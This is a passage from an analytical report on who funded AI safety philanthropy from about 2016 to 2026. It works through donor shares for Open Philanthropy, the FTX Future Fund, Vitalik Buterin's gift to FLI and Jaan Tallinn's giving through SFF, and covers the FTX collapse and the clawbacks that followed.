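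The $6.99m includes spending that Open Philanthropy paid for at MIRI, FHI and CHAI, so it overstates what other donors gave. But Farquhar made the forecast early in the year, before rising cryptocurrency prices brought MIRI extra donations and before Tallinn began to fund a grant programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports researchers. The forecast therefore leaves out this money. These two errors affect the share in opposite directions, and either could move it by several percentage points.

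The $55m grant to CSET had a similar effect in 2019. It made up 90% of that year's known commitments, but only a fifth of it was due in the first year. Known instalments still almost doubled from 2017 to 2019, so the change between those years was not only a result of counting whole grants in the year they were committed.

### Estimates made at the time

Others tried to measure the field's funding in these years, mostly to compare AI safety with other causes. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement gave about $40m to reduce risks from AI in 2019. This was about a tenth of the movement's $416m total and close to the $41m for biosecurity.

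80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database and, according to Maule's later description, added best guesses for undocumented giving. Its $40m total can't include the full CSET grant, which was larger on its own. It may have divided the grant over several years, in which case the $27.4m of known instalments would give Open Philanthropy 69% of the total. Or it may have counted CSET under another cause, which would reduce the known instalments to $16.4m, or 41%. Both shares would be higher if any grants are missing from the first table.

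In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a much wider range, estimating that the world spent between $10m and $50m on reducing AI risk in 2020. Open Philanthropy's known grants had instalments totalling $16.1m due that year, which is about a third of his upper figure and more than his lower one. The lower figure is possible only if he excluded most of CSET's budget or some of the other recipients. His range shows how small the field was, but it is too wide for calculating any donor's share.

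Maule's spreadsheet covers more years and relies on published grants, without estimating undocumented ones. It contained $2.6bn of grants since 2012, about 63% of them for global health. Maule sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into a few broad causes and grouped AI with pandemics and other long-term risks. A reader asked him to separate AI from biological and nuclear risks. Because the published totals combine them, they show how much money went to long-term causes and who gave it, but not the largest donor's share of AI safety funding.

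Another reader asked why Maule's 2019 figures differed from 80,000 Hours' figures. Maule replied that he had excluded areas such as criminal justice reform, while 80,000 Hours seemed to have included everything in the database. This difference affects the movement's total more than the figure for AI. A third reader suspected that multi-year grants had made animal welfare funding look high in 2021 and low in 2022.

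The 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* gives different numbers for the same years. Its compiler adjusted for inflation, kept some grants that Maule had excluded, and removed double counting differently.

### Whether Open Philanthropy had a near-monopoly

If a near-monopoly means supplying at least 80% of the money, Open Philanthropy had one in 2017 only when the whole OpenAI grant is counted in that year, rather than spread over its instalments. Even with the whole grant counted, including company safety teams would raise other funding for 2017 to Farquhar's full $9.09m and lower Open Philanthropy's share from 84% to just under 80%.

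Open Philanthropy did not reach that level in 2016. Its known commitments were 71% of the total if Musk's gift is counted entirely in 2015, and 55% if the total includes what FLI's grantees spent in 2016. Even so, it had become the largest donor by commitment, a year after being a minor partner in Musk's grant round. This change was real, since the grant to CHAI created a new research centre and Musk's first-round money was running down on a fixed schedule.

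Other donors' giving in 2019 has to be estimated from multi-year totals. McAleese put SFF's AI safety grants at about $30m from 2019 until 2023, with $7m in 2022 and $13m in the first round of 2023. That leaves about $10m for 2019 to 2021, or $23m if the $30m doesn't include the 2023 round. His figures for the Long-Term Future Fund leave at most $2.7m for the years before 2022. Together, the two funds therefore gave roughly $13m to $26m by the end of 2021.

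Even if all $26m had gone out in 2019, Open Philanthropy would have supplied 70% of the three funds' money by award year and just over half by instalment. If the $26m was spread evenly over three years, which is more realistic, Open Philanthropy's share was 88% by award year and 76% by instalment. Both funds probably gave less in 2019 than later, which would raise these shares further, but the calculations leave out gifts made directly to organisations.

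Too few amounts are known for 2018 and 2020 to calculate a share for either year. Adding up the whole period avoids this problem and makes the dating of grants much less important. For Open Philanthropy, the table uses a lower figure of $119m, the total of the known grants, and an upper figure of $234m, from McAleese's count.

| Other donors included, 2016 to 2021 | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other donors ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share |
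|---|---|---|---|
| SFF and Long-Term Future Fund | 119–234 | 13–26 | 82–95% |
| The same, plus the 2021 cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | 119–234 | 32–45 | 72–88% |
| The same, plus Farquhar's non-company spending for 2016 and 2017 | 119–234 | 44–57 | 67–84% |

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the philanthropic money for the period under all three counts. "Near-monopoly" fairly describes the first row, where the denominator contains only the main grantmaking funds, but it is doubtful for the second and third rows, which include more of the field's other income. The third row still omits direct gifts from 2018 to 2020, but it counts some of Open Philanthropy's money twice because it includes the recipients' budgets.

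Leaving out the entire OpenAI grant lowers the bottom of the third row's range from 67% to 61%. Open Philanthropy's share over the whole period therefore depended much less on that grant than its 2017 share did.

Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have a near-monopoly by 2021. The other donors in the first table gave $35m to $40m that year, so it would have needed to commit at least $138m to supply four-fifths of the total. That is almost twice what McAleese counted for it in 2022. It may well have remained the largest donor, but confirming that would require a full count of its 2021 grants. The cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI alone were larger than Open Philanthropy's renewed grant to CHAI.

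### Why one donor's share was so high

Open Philanthropy thought that few others wanted to fund this work. In its 2020 post, it wrote that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. It considered their reasons understandable: the risks were speculative and too distant for most organisations to plan for, and it might be impossible to forecast them even roughly or do anything about them until later.

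Open Philanthropy has since described the same situation in more general terms. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), it explains that it sometimes enters areas with "virtually no funding", which can be a sign of great promise but also of great uncertainty. It presents this as one deliberate strategy among several; another is joining well-funded fields that still have good opportunities.

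Open Philanthropy became the dominant donor in AI safety because the field was so small. By McAleese's count, AI safety received only about 12% of the $2.6bn that Open Philanthropy had given to all causes by 2023. In 2017 the rest of the field had about $7m, which any donor could have matched with a grant only a little larger than CHAI's first one.

Open Philanthropy reported that its annual spending on AI governance fluctuated greatly, depending on how much time its staff had and which opportunities they found, so the size of its fortune doesn't explain the year-to-year changes either. A low total could simply mean that the staff had found no large project like CSET.

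Other donors may also have stayed away because they expected Open Philanthropy to pay for the best projects. This can't be tested from the grant totals, which don't include gifts that people decided against. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave others more influence over its money when it began using a group called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support to set the size of some AI safety grants, including MIRI's. Moskovitz and Tuna remained the donors, so this had no effect on their share.

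Open Philanthropy's share could fall quickly once others gave more, even if its own giving kept growing. In 2017, a donor needed about $28m to supply four-fifths of the money, less than the OpenAI grant. In 2021, a donor would have needed about five times as much for the same share.

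## Cryptocurrency money and the FTX Future Fund, 2021 to 2023

Cryptocurrency made Vitalik Buterin one of the field's largest donors in 2021. Besides supporting MIRI, he gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8m, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. That is about twice McAleese's total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023. FLI kept most of the gift, so it had little effect on who paid for AI safety work in the next few years.

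### What FLI did with Buterin's gift

FLI could spend only what it received from selling the coins. A large sale can push down a cryptocurrency's price, which may fall as soon as traders expect the sale. This happened in May 2021, when Buterin gave a tenth of all available Shiba Inu coins to Covid relief in India. Fortune (2021) reported that the coin's price then fell by 33%, and that two other coins he donated fell by 44% and 57%. Falls of that size would have cut $665.8m to between about $290m and $450m. This range is only illustrative, because FLI may have sold at better prices and the $665.8m may already reflect a fall.

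The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and partly an endowment, which helps guarantee the organisation's independence. Buterin is FLI's largest donor "by far" but has no role in its decisions. A related organisation probably holds most of the endowment. FLI's *2023 financial statement* shows total assets of only $11.8m at the end of 2022 and $1.8m a year later, but FLI was still covering its deficit from the endowment in 2024. One related body, the Future of Life Foundation, received about $25m in 2022 and reported no expenses, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation*. Even if all of that money came from Buterin, it would be less than 4% of the gift's original value.

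FLI's grantmaking figures are clearest for 2024, when it spent about $17m and gave 49% of this, or $8.3m, to other organisations. It received just $85,000 in new donations that year, so Buterin's money paid for almost all of these grants. Not all of them were for AI safety, and McAleese estimated the AI safety portion at $5m. In 2023, FLI expanded a fellowship named after Buterin for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who study existential risks from AI, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025). FLI's income in 2023 was $624,714, including $600,000 from one person, and it also relied on Buterin's gift for the rest of that year's budget.

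Buterin's share therefore depends almost entirely on when the money is counted. For 2021, the other known amounts are at least $13.3m from Open Philanthropy and $35m to $40m from Tallinn and the cryptocurrency donors to MIRI. If the whole gift counts as AI safety funding in that year, Buterin's share is:

665.8 / (665.8 + 13.3 + 40) = 93%

Open Philanthropy's 2021 total is incomplete, but Buterin's share would still be 85% if that total were $73m, McAleese's figure for 2022. If FLI's grants are counted in the year FLI makes them, Buterin supplied 6% of philanthropic funding in 2024 on McAleese's estimate, or 9% if all $8.3m went to AI safety.

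Counting FLI's grants when it makes them is better for comparing donors, because grantees can't hire anyone with money that stays in an endowment. Even if FLI had realised only half of the gift's original value, spending that evenly over ten years would have come to about $33m a year, four times its grants in 2024.

### How the Future Fund gave its money

The FTX Future Fund planned to spend much faster. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency companies, and Bankman-Fried was its main donor. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. In February 2022 they announced that they would distribute at least $100m that year and could in principle spend up to $1bn. The announcement, available in Marginal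 Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), lists the safe development of AI and reducing the risk of biological catastrophes among the fund's interests.

The team found projects in three ways. It held an open call for three weeks from 28 February, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them. It also set aside more than $100m for a regranting programme, which gave independent part-time grantmakers their own budgets for about six months. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 regrantors, with typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April the programme had more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets of only $100,000. The fund's staff checked the regrantors' recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. The staff also made 25 grants and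 investments outside these programmes.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132m by mid-June 2022. The table shows how much of this was for AI. The percentages are calculated from the team's figures, which are rounded, so the rows don't add up exactly to the totals.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total ($m) | AI grants | AI amount ($m) | AI share of money |
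|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 | 7% |
| All | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 | 15% |

AI received more grants than any other area but less money than effective altruism ($34m) or biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30m). The largest AI grant the team described was $5m for Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Lionel Levine at Cornell University received $1.5m for work on alignment theory. Many grants were far smaller, including more than 20 of $3,000 to $20,000 for students' summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

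More than half of the AI money went through regrantors, so many people chose how to spend one donor's wealth. Fewer people made these choices than the number of regrantors suggests, because over half of them had made no grants by June. The fund was also not fully separate from Open Philanthropy. It employed Beckstead and received help from Open Philanthropy staff, whom the team thanked in its update.

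The Future Fund's team expected other funders to pay for most of its best staff-led projects if it did not, but thought it would not have known about most of the regrants without the regranting programme. Since regranting was the main channel for AI, the fund's AI grants probably added more new work than its grants in other areas. However, the team made these judgements after only a few months, before it could assess the results.

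### How much was for AI safety

McAleese estimated that the fund gave about $20m to AI safety from February to June, the same as the fund's own figure for AI. He reached about $32m by counting grants in the fund's database up to August. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a similar *New York Times* estimate of $30m.

All of these figures could be too low, because some grants under other headings also helped the field. For example, the fund gave $2m to the team that runs LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish and discuss work, and about $14m to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises conferences and supports student groups. Some of the people these organisations helped went on to work on AI safety. The same is true of similar grants by Open Philanthropy, and McAleese's AI totals don't include either funder's grants of this kind.

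The totals for all causes are less consistent. Forbes put giving by the whole FTX Foundation at $160m by September 2022. That is more than the $132m in the June update, but the foundation also had activities outside the Future Fund. The Forum's page on the fund gives only about $100m. A commenter on FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship had disappeared from the fund's public list of grants after 31 August, so a count of the grants can depend on which archived copy of the list the compiler uses.

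If the fund had carried out its launch plan in full, the shares would have been very different. With 15% going to AI, as in the first months, total giving of $100m would have meant $15m for AI, and $1bn about $150m. At that rate, the fund would have had to give about $480m to all causes to match the $73m that McAleese counted for Open Philanthropy in 2022. It was well below that pace when its money ran out, so it was never close to being the largest AI safety donor.

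### The collapse and the claims on grantees

In November 2022, a report by the news site CoinDesk raised doubts about FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of using billions of dollars of customers' money to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

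The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed. Fortune (2022) reported that they announced this in an open letter the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, while a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) gives the day of the filing. The team wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Grantees still waiting for payments lost income they had planned on. Those who already had the money faced a possible clawback, and some tried to repay it before a court could order them to.

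Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects, agreed to repay about $26.8m to the estate, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. This was the largest settlement with a charity in the effective altruism movement. The charity's American arm returned all of the roughly $22.5m it had received in 2022, and in exchange the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7m from 2018 and 2019. The remaining $4.2m or so presumably came from the British arm. Zachary Robinson, the charity's interim American chief executive, said an internal investigation had found no evidence that the trustees knew about the fraud.

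This settlement probably had little effect on the $32m for AI safety. The Future Fund's largest known grant to Effective Ventures was for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the fund did not classify that grant as AI.

GiveWell received $1.5m of FTX money through an intermediary, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it to charities in May 2022. The FTX estate later asked each of the two organisations to repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell settled in May 2024 by repaying $625,000 from unrestricted funds, which protected the charities it had supported from claims. If the New Ventures Fund repaid the same amount, the estate recovered $1.25m, or 83% of the grant.

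Small grantees faced less risk of being sued. According to a commenter on *habryka's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, who had read the court filing for the Effective Ventures settlement, the estate considered it uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of regrants. In early 2024, FTX also became more likely to repay its customers in full. Some lawyers said that clawback cases without fraud allegations would then serve little financial purpose, according to reporting that Longterm Wiki reproduced.

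The estate's deadline for filing most claims was November 2024. The post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* says that recipients should have been safe from clawbacks after that unless the estate had already filed a complaint or they had agreed to extend the deadline. One commenter warned that grantees outside the United States might face longer limits, such as six years in New Zealand, but considered the risk mostly hypothetical. Another had received a grant too small to be worth pursuing, waited until the deadline passed and donated the whole amount to other charities. Such donations are another reason court records can't show exactly how much FTX money stayed in the field.

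McAleese left out grants after 1 August 2022 because he understood that recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy. American law makes payments from the last 90 days before a filing easier to recover. But Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received in 2022, and GiveWell's money had already reached other charities by May. The August cut-off is a reasonable way to avoid counting doubtful late grants, but it doesn't separate the money that grantees kept from the money they lost.

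### Three ways to calculate the 2022 shares

The calculations below include four funders, and only the Future Fund's amount varies. They use McAleese's estimates of AI safety grants for Open Philanthropy ($73m) and SFF ($7m). They assume $3m for the LTFF, somewhat less than the $4.3m he gives for 2023.

**Announced grants.** The Future Fund's amount is McAleese's $32m. It includes promises that the fund may never have paid and excludes anything it announced after 1 August. The shares are:

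Open Philanthropy: 73 / (73 + 32 + 7 + 3) = 63%

Future Fund: 32 / (73 + 32 + 7 + 3) = 28%

The Future Fund paid an estimated $20m in AI grants. No list of its payments is available, so this estimate assumes that it paid all the AI grants it had made by mid-June and none of the later ones. The true amount could be higher, since the fund made decisions quickly and may have paid some grants from July, or lower if it was paying large grants in instalments.

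AI safety grantees kept the whole $20m if the estate recovered nothing from them. If they returned every large AI grant that can be identified in the June update ($5m to Ought, $1.5m to Levine's group and the single staff-led AI grant of $5m), they kept $8.5m. This low figure is only an illustration, because the actual settlements with these grantees could have been quite different.

| Future Fund money counted | Future Fund ($m) | All four funders ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share | Future Fund's share | Two-donor share | HHI |
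|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 32 | 115 | 63% | 28% | 91% | 4,800 |
| Paid | 20 | 103 | 71% | 19% | 90% | 5,500 |
| Kept, if large grants were returned | 8.5 | 91.5 | 80% | 9% | 89% | 6,500 |

The Future Fund is the second-largest donor in every row, although its lead over SFF is small in the last one. Open Philanthropy's share rises by 17 percentage points from the first row to the last, although its own giving does not change. The Future Fund's losses make Open Philanthropy's money a larger part of the remaining total, so the two-donor share barely moves and does not show the effect of the collapse.

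SFF's amount is also uncertain. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) puts its 2022 giving to all causes at roughly $18m. Counting all $18m as AI safety funding would lower Open Philanthropy's share of announced grants to 58% and the Future Fund's to 25%.

The second calculation is also inconsistent because it counts payments for the Future Fund but commitments for Open Philanthropy. Some of Open Philanthropy's $73m was probably for later years, but the figure leaves out payments due in 2022 on older grants, including about $13.4m to CSET and CHAI if it paid in equal yearly instalments (arithmetic). These errors at least partly cancel out.

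The best calculation depends on what the share is meant to measure. Announced grants show what grantees expected in the summer of 2022, when some were already hiring or turning down other jobs. Payments are a better measure of who funded the year's work. The money grantees kept shows who ultimately bore the cost, but the repayments came later. GiveWell, for example, returned money from its unrestricted funds in 2024, after charities had already received its 2022 grants, so its other donors in effect paid for part of those grants. The first row is the most consistent with the commitment-based counts for other years, but it overstates the Future Fund's eventual importance.

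### Why the Anthropic investment doesn't count

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was $500m to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The *New York Times* included it when it reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530m to over 70 AI-related organisations. If the investment counted as AI safety philanthropy, FTX would have supplied 87% of the 2022 total and Open Philanthropy only 12%:

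(500 + 32) / (115 + 500) = 87%

The main reason to leave out FTX's investment in Anthropic is that FTX received shares, which, unlike a grant, remained an asset that could benefit its creditors. The estate later obtained court approval for procedures to sell the shares and reported a "significant appreciation" in their value, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. By then, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4bn in Anthropic, and Google up to $2bn. Counting FTX's purchase as a gift would mean counting those investments too, since all three companies received shares or similar rights in return.

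Anthropic also spends much of its money on building and selling AI models. The donor shares here exclude spending on safety teams at Anthropic and other companies.

The same rule should apply to the Future Fund's own investments. Its $132m included $10m for a vaccine company and $1m for Manifold Markets, a prediction market platform. Neither company's work was mainly AI safety, so removing these investments would probably not change the fund's AI total.

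### How Open Philanthropy responded

Open Philanthropy offered help to people who had lost Future Fund grants. It recommended a total of $753,162 for individuals among them who were changing careers, equal to about 2% of the fund's announced AI safety money. Its total relief was larger, because it listed other awards from the same programme separately, including those to organisations. It classified the $753,162 as support for the wider community working on catastrophic risks, so a count of grants with an AI label would miss any part that helped AI safety researchers.

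However, it didn't replace the Future Fund's planned spending. Skoglund and Jona reported that Open Philanthropy had raised its cost-effectiveness bar in 2022, so a project had to promise more benefit per dollar to receive a grant. They mentioned this when discussing its global health work, so it isn't clear how much the higher bar affected AI safety. Besides the pressure FTX's collapse put on its budget, Open Philanthropy had less capital available than a year earlier, according to Karnofsky, though he added that public estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth understated what it had left.

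By September 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff rather than money. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, said the teams couldn't evaluate every plausible grant, and she was the only grantmaker who focused mainly on technical safety. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving to all causes from $650m in 2022 to $700m in 2023. It was also hiring for 16 positions on global catastrophic risks. Skoglund and Jona therefore thought the field could use more money even though its largest donor still had money to spend.

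Open Philanthropy also became less involved in the LTFF, which it had supported for years. An Open Philanthropy employee resigned as the fund's chair, and Open Philanthropy switched from direct grants to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5m. This was meant to make the two organisations more independent of each other, but it also made the LTFF more reliant on finding new donors. In September 2023, the LTFF expected a shortfall of about $450,000 a month for the next six months.

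### The 2023 shares

McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $46m to AI safety in 2023, SFF about $30m and the LTFF $4.3m. Together they gave $80.3m, so the shares are:

Open Philanthropy: 46 / 80.3 = 57%

SFF: 30 / 80.3 = 37%

The two-donor share is 95% and the HHI about 4,700. By this count, Open Philanthropy's share was lower than in 2022 and had not returned to its level before FTX arrived, which was at least 67% for 2016 to 2021 as a whole. But the field still depended on two donors, because Tallinn, whose giving through SFF grew that year, had replaced Bankman-Fried as the second-largest.

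The total fell by about $35m, or 30%, from the $115m announced in 2022. The Future Fund's disappearance removed $32m, and Open Philanthropy gave $27m less. SFF offset $23m of these losses and the LTFF about $1m. Open Philanthropy's decline contributed almost as much to the fall as the FTX collapse did, and more if the Future Fund paid only $20m.

Some of these changes may reflect differences in how grants were counted rather than in what donors gave. McAleese's figures show SFF's AI safety grants more than quadrupling, from $7m to $30m. Skoglund and Jona's figures for SFF's grants to all causes show a proportionally smaller rise, from about $18m to an expected $30m to $42m. McAleese's figures may therefore exaggerate the growth, because AI safety is very unlikely to have gone from well under half of SFF's giving to nearly all of it in a single year.

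Open Philanthropy's fall from $73m to $46m is also uncertain because of its multi-year grants. In July 2023, McAleese projected that the main effective altruism funders would give about 30% less than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona thought he was probably underestimating Open Philanthropy, but they still expected a decline.

The next table shows how other choices would change the 2023 shares. The second row adds $10m for Longview and $5m for FLI. Longview expected to advise on more than $10m in 2023 across all its causes, and the FLI amount is McAleese's estimate for 2024. The third row assumes that 86% of SFF's $30m went to AI, the same share as in its 2025 grants. The last row multiplies Open Philanthropy's amount by the ratio of its own 2024 figure ($168m) to McAleese's count for that year ($63.6m). All the shares are calculated from the dollar amounts.

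| Count for 2023 | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Total ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share | SFF's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures for three funds | 46 | 80.3 | 57% | 37% |
| The same, plus Longview and FLI | 46 | 95.3 | 48% | 31% |
| Three funds, with 86% of SFF's money | 46 | 76.1 | 60% | 34% |
| Three funds, with Open Philanthropy increased | 121.5 | 155.8 | 78% | 19% |

The first three rows support the view that Open Philanthropy's share was lower in 2023 than before FTX. The last row suggests that this could be an effect of McAleese's narrow definition, but it is the least reliable, because the 2024 gap may not apply to 2023 and the calculation uses a broad count for only one of the three funds. Applying the same increase to Open Philanthropy in 2022 would also raise its share that year, from 63% to 82%, so under either definition its share was slightly lower in 2023 than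 in the 2022 count of announced grants.

New funds did little to reduce the reliance on the two main donors. Skoglund and Jona listed five grantmaking bodies started in 2023, four of which together planned to give $8.5m to $9.7m. Not all of this was for AI, and Skoglund and Jona didn't know how much of it was additional money. Tallinn was the main donor to the first round of Lightspeed Grants, one of the new funds, and McAleese already included its grants in SFF's total. Researchers could now apply to more funds, but several of these might get their money from the same donor.

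The shortage seems to have affected small projects most. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications and the Nonlinear Network, another new fund, received about 500, though both had relatively little money to give. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects to fund, but that in the past month or two they had begun to lack money instead. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, and many of the applications may not have deserved funding. The growth of the field may also have increased demand. Still, his account is consistent with the LTFF's monthly shortfall, and both suggest that Open Philanthropy's remaining money was not reaching many of the small projects that regrantors had been able to fund within days.

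## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2026

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer and technology investor, became the field's second-largest donor when FTX collapsed. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor to address the danger. His wealth includes money from Skype, profits from cryptocurrency and a stake in Anthropic, where he led a $124m investment round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*. He gives mostly through SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations for donors, who then pay the grants. For each application, evaluators called Recommenders enter a curve estimating how much good each further dollar would do. The donor enters similar curves for how much money to entrust to each Recommender. Software simulates many ways of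 delegating the money and produces a list of grants, which the donor can adjust.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows how the process worked for the AI Futures Project. Twelve Recommenders sat on three panels, called tracks. The Main Track recommended $71,000 for the project, the Freedom Track $352,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. A simulated Recommender, which averages the views of all the others, added $82,000, for a total of $505,000. Many people influence an SFF grant, but Tallinn was the only donor in that round and could have stopped paying at any time.

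### Tallinn's yearly giving

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, equal to the value of 20,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, at its lowest price that year. The minimum for 2021 was $14.4m. Tallinn reported $22m in grants for that year in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), slightly more than the outside estimate of $15m to $20m. The minimum for 2024 was $42m, and he reported $51m in grants and another $2m for administration and software in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

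His grants grew by a factor of 2.3 between those two years, while his pledged minimum nearly tripled with the price of ether. Some of his growing importance as a donor may therefore have come from the formula he chose in 2020. The pledge ran through 2024, so he no longer has a published minimum.

SFF's totals cover every year since 2019. The first column of amounts comes from SFF's own chart, which Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* reproduces up to 2025. The second is the sum of the rounds in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later notices, plus the committee grants listed separately for 2024.

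| Year | SFF's chart ($m) | Announced rounds and listed grants ($m) | Tallinn's own total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2.0 | – |
| 2020 | 5 | 5.4 | – |
| 2021 | 20 | 19.4 | 22 |
| 2022 | 16 | 18.1 | – |
| 2023 | 33 | 42.3 | – |
| 2024 | 41 | 40.6 | 51 |
| 2025 | 35 | 34.9 | – |
| 2026 | 64 | 63.6 | – |

The two SFF series differ most in 2023. The announcement for the second half of that year includes $9.62m from Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to add because he had paid for those grants too. Without them, the year's total is $32.7m, which matches the chart. The chart therefore understates Tallinn's 2023 giving and makes it appear to grow by about a quarter in 2024, when the fuller totals show almost no change.

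### Why the 2024 figures differ

McAleese's total of $19.86m for SFF in 2024 covers only that year's main grant round. It omits a $4.1m round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which are devices built into AI chips to verify or limit how people use them. The larger omission is the $16.6m that SFF's Initiative Committee gave through 28 grants that year. The committee is a small group, including Tallinn, that chooses grants without waiting for applications. The three amounts add up to $40.6m, which accounts for the $41m on SFF's chart.

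Speculation grants, which SFF pays before a round is finished, don't explain the gap. The $19.86m already includes $3.99m in speculation grants that SFF later endorsed, plus the $0.85m by which some of these grants exceeded the final recommendations. Matching pledges don't explain it either, because SFF only introduced them in 2025.

The gap between $19.86m and the $13.2m that McAleese counted as AI safety comes from how AI safety is defined. Only about $0.8m of it appears to have gone to obviously unrelated work, in grants to three biosecurity groups, a food resilience charity, a charter cities institute and a magazine. Most of the remaining $5.9m probably went to policy groups and research organisations whose work overlaps with AI safety but did not fit McAleese's definition.

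The committee's grants are also a mix of AI safety and other work. About $10.2m went to recipients or projects that mention AI or flexHEGs, including $4m to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for its Safe AI for Humanity programme. The rest includes $1m for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, which is hard to count as AI safety, and $1.72m for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and is easier to include.

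Tallinn paid $2.7m of the flexHEG round, while FLI paid $1m and another donor, Blake Borgeson, paid $0.4m. Adding Tallinn's $2.7m to McAleese's $13.2m and the committee's $10.2m gives $26.1m for AI safety. Tallinn paid $39.2m through SFF for all causes, about $12m less than his own total for the year. The difference could be gifts he made outside SFF or grants that SFF dated differently.

The table shows how each amount affects the 2024 shares. It keeps McAleese's $11.5m for other philanthropic donors and leaves out government and company money. It uses two figures for Open Philanthropy, McAleese's $63.6m and the organisation's own $168m. The percentages are calculated from these amounts.

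| Tallinn's giving in 2024 | Amount ($m) | Tallinn's share (Open Philanthropy at $63.6m) | Open Philanthropy's share | Tallinn's share (Open Philanthropy at $168m) | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main round, AI safety only | 13.2 | 15% | 72% | 7% | 87% |
| Main round, all causes | 19.9 | 21% | 67% | 10% | 84% |
| All SFF channels, AI safety only | 26.1 | 26% | 63% | 13% | 82% |
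| All SFF channels, all causes | 39.2 | 34% | 56% | 18% | 77% |
| Tallinn's own total | 51.0 | 40% | 50% | 22% | 73% |

Estimates of Tallinn's share range from 7% to 40%, but the extremes come from counting one donor narrowly and the other broadly. More consistent comparisons give him 26% (the $26.1m against McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy) or 18% (the $39.2m against Open Philanthropy's own figure). McAleese's original count gives him 15%, so it probably understates his importance.

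The omissions also distort the trend from 2023 to 2024. McAleese's figures show SFF's AI safety funding falling from $30m to $13.2m, which raises Open Philanthropy's share of the three main funds from 57% to 79%. If Tallinn's 2024 funding is counted as $26.1m instead, the share rises only to 68% (arithmetic). About half of the apparent increase therefore comes from the missing grants. In 2024 Tallinn began to make much of his giving through a committee whose grants McAleese left out, so his giving did not fall by more than half, as the SFF figures suggest.

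### The 2025 round

SFF recommended 88 grants totaling $34.33m in 2025, and Tallinn was again the only donor. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a slightly higher figure of $34.92m for the amount the fund expected to distribute.

The breakdown that gives AI 86% and biosecurity 7% is one person's classification, published on the EA Forum. He looked briefly at the websites of 89 organisations, considered their work over the previous two years and assigned each to one or two causes. For each cause he calculated a minimum, which counted only grants to organisations he was confident worked mainly on it, and a maximum, which added the full grants to organisations that worked partly on it. His estimate is the midpoint, which for AI was $29.4m, in a range from $28.2m to $30.6m, or 82% to 89% of the total.

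This range accounts for uncertainty about how organisations divide their work, but not for disagreement over what AI safety means. The compiler counted any work on AI, a broader definition than McAleese's, which probably explains much of the difference between 86% in 2025 and McAleese's 66% for the main 2024 round. The compiler also thought that SFF had supported a wider range of causes in earlier years, so using 86% for those years would probably overstate its AI safety funding.

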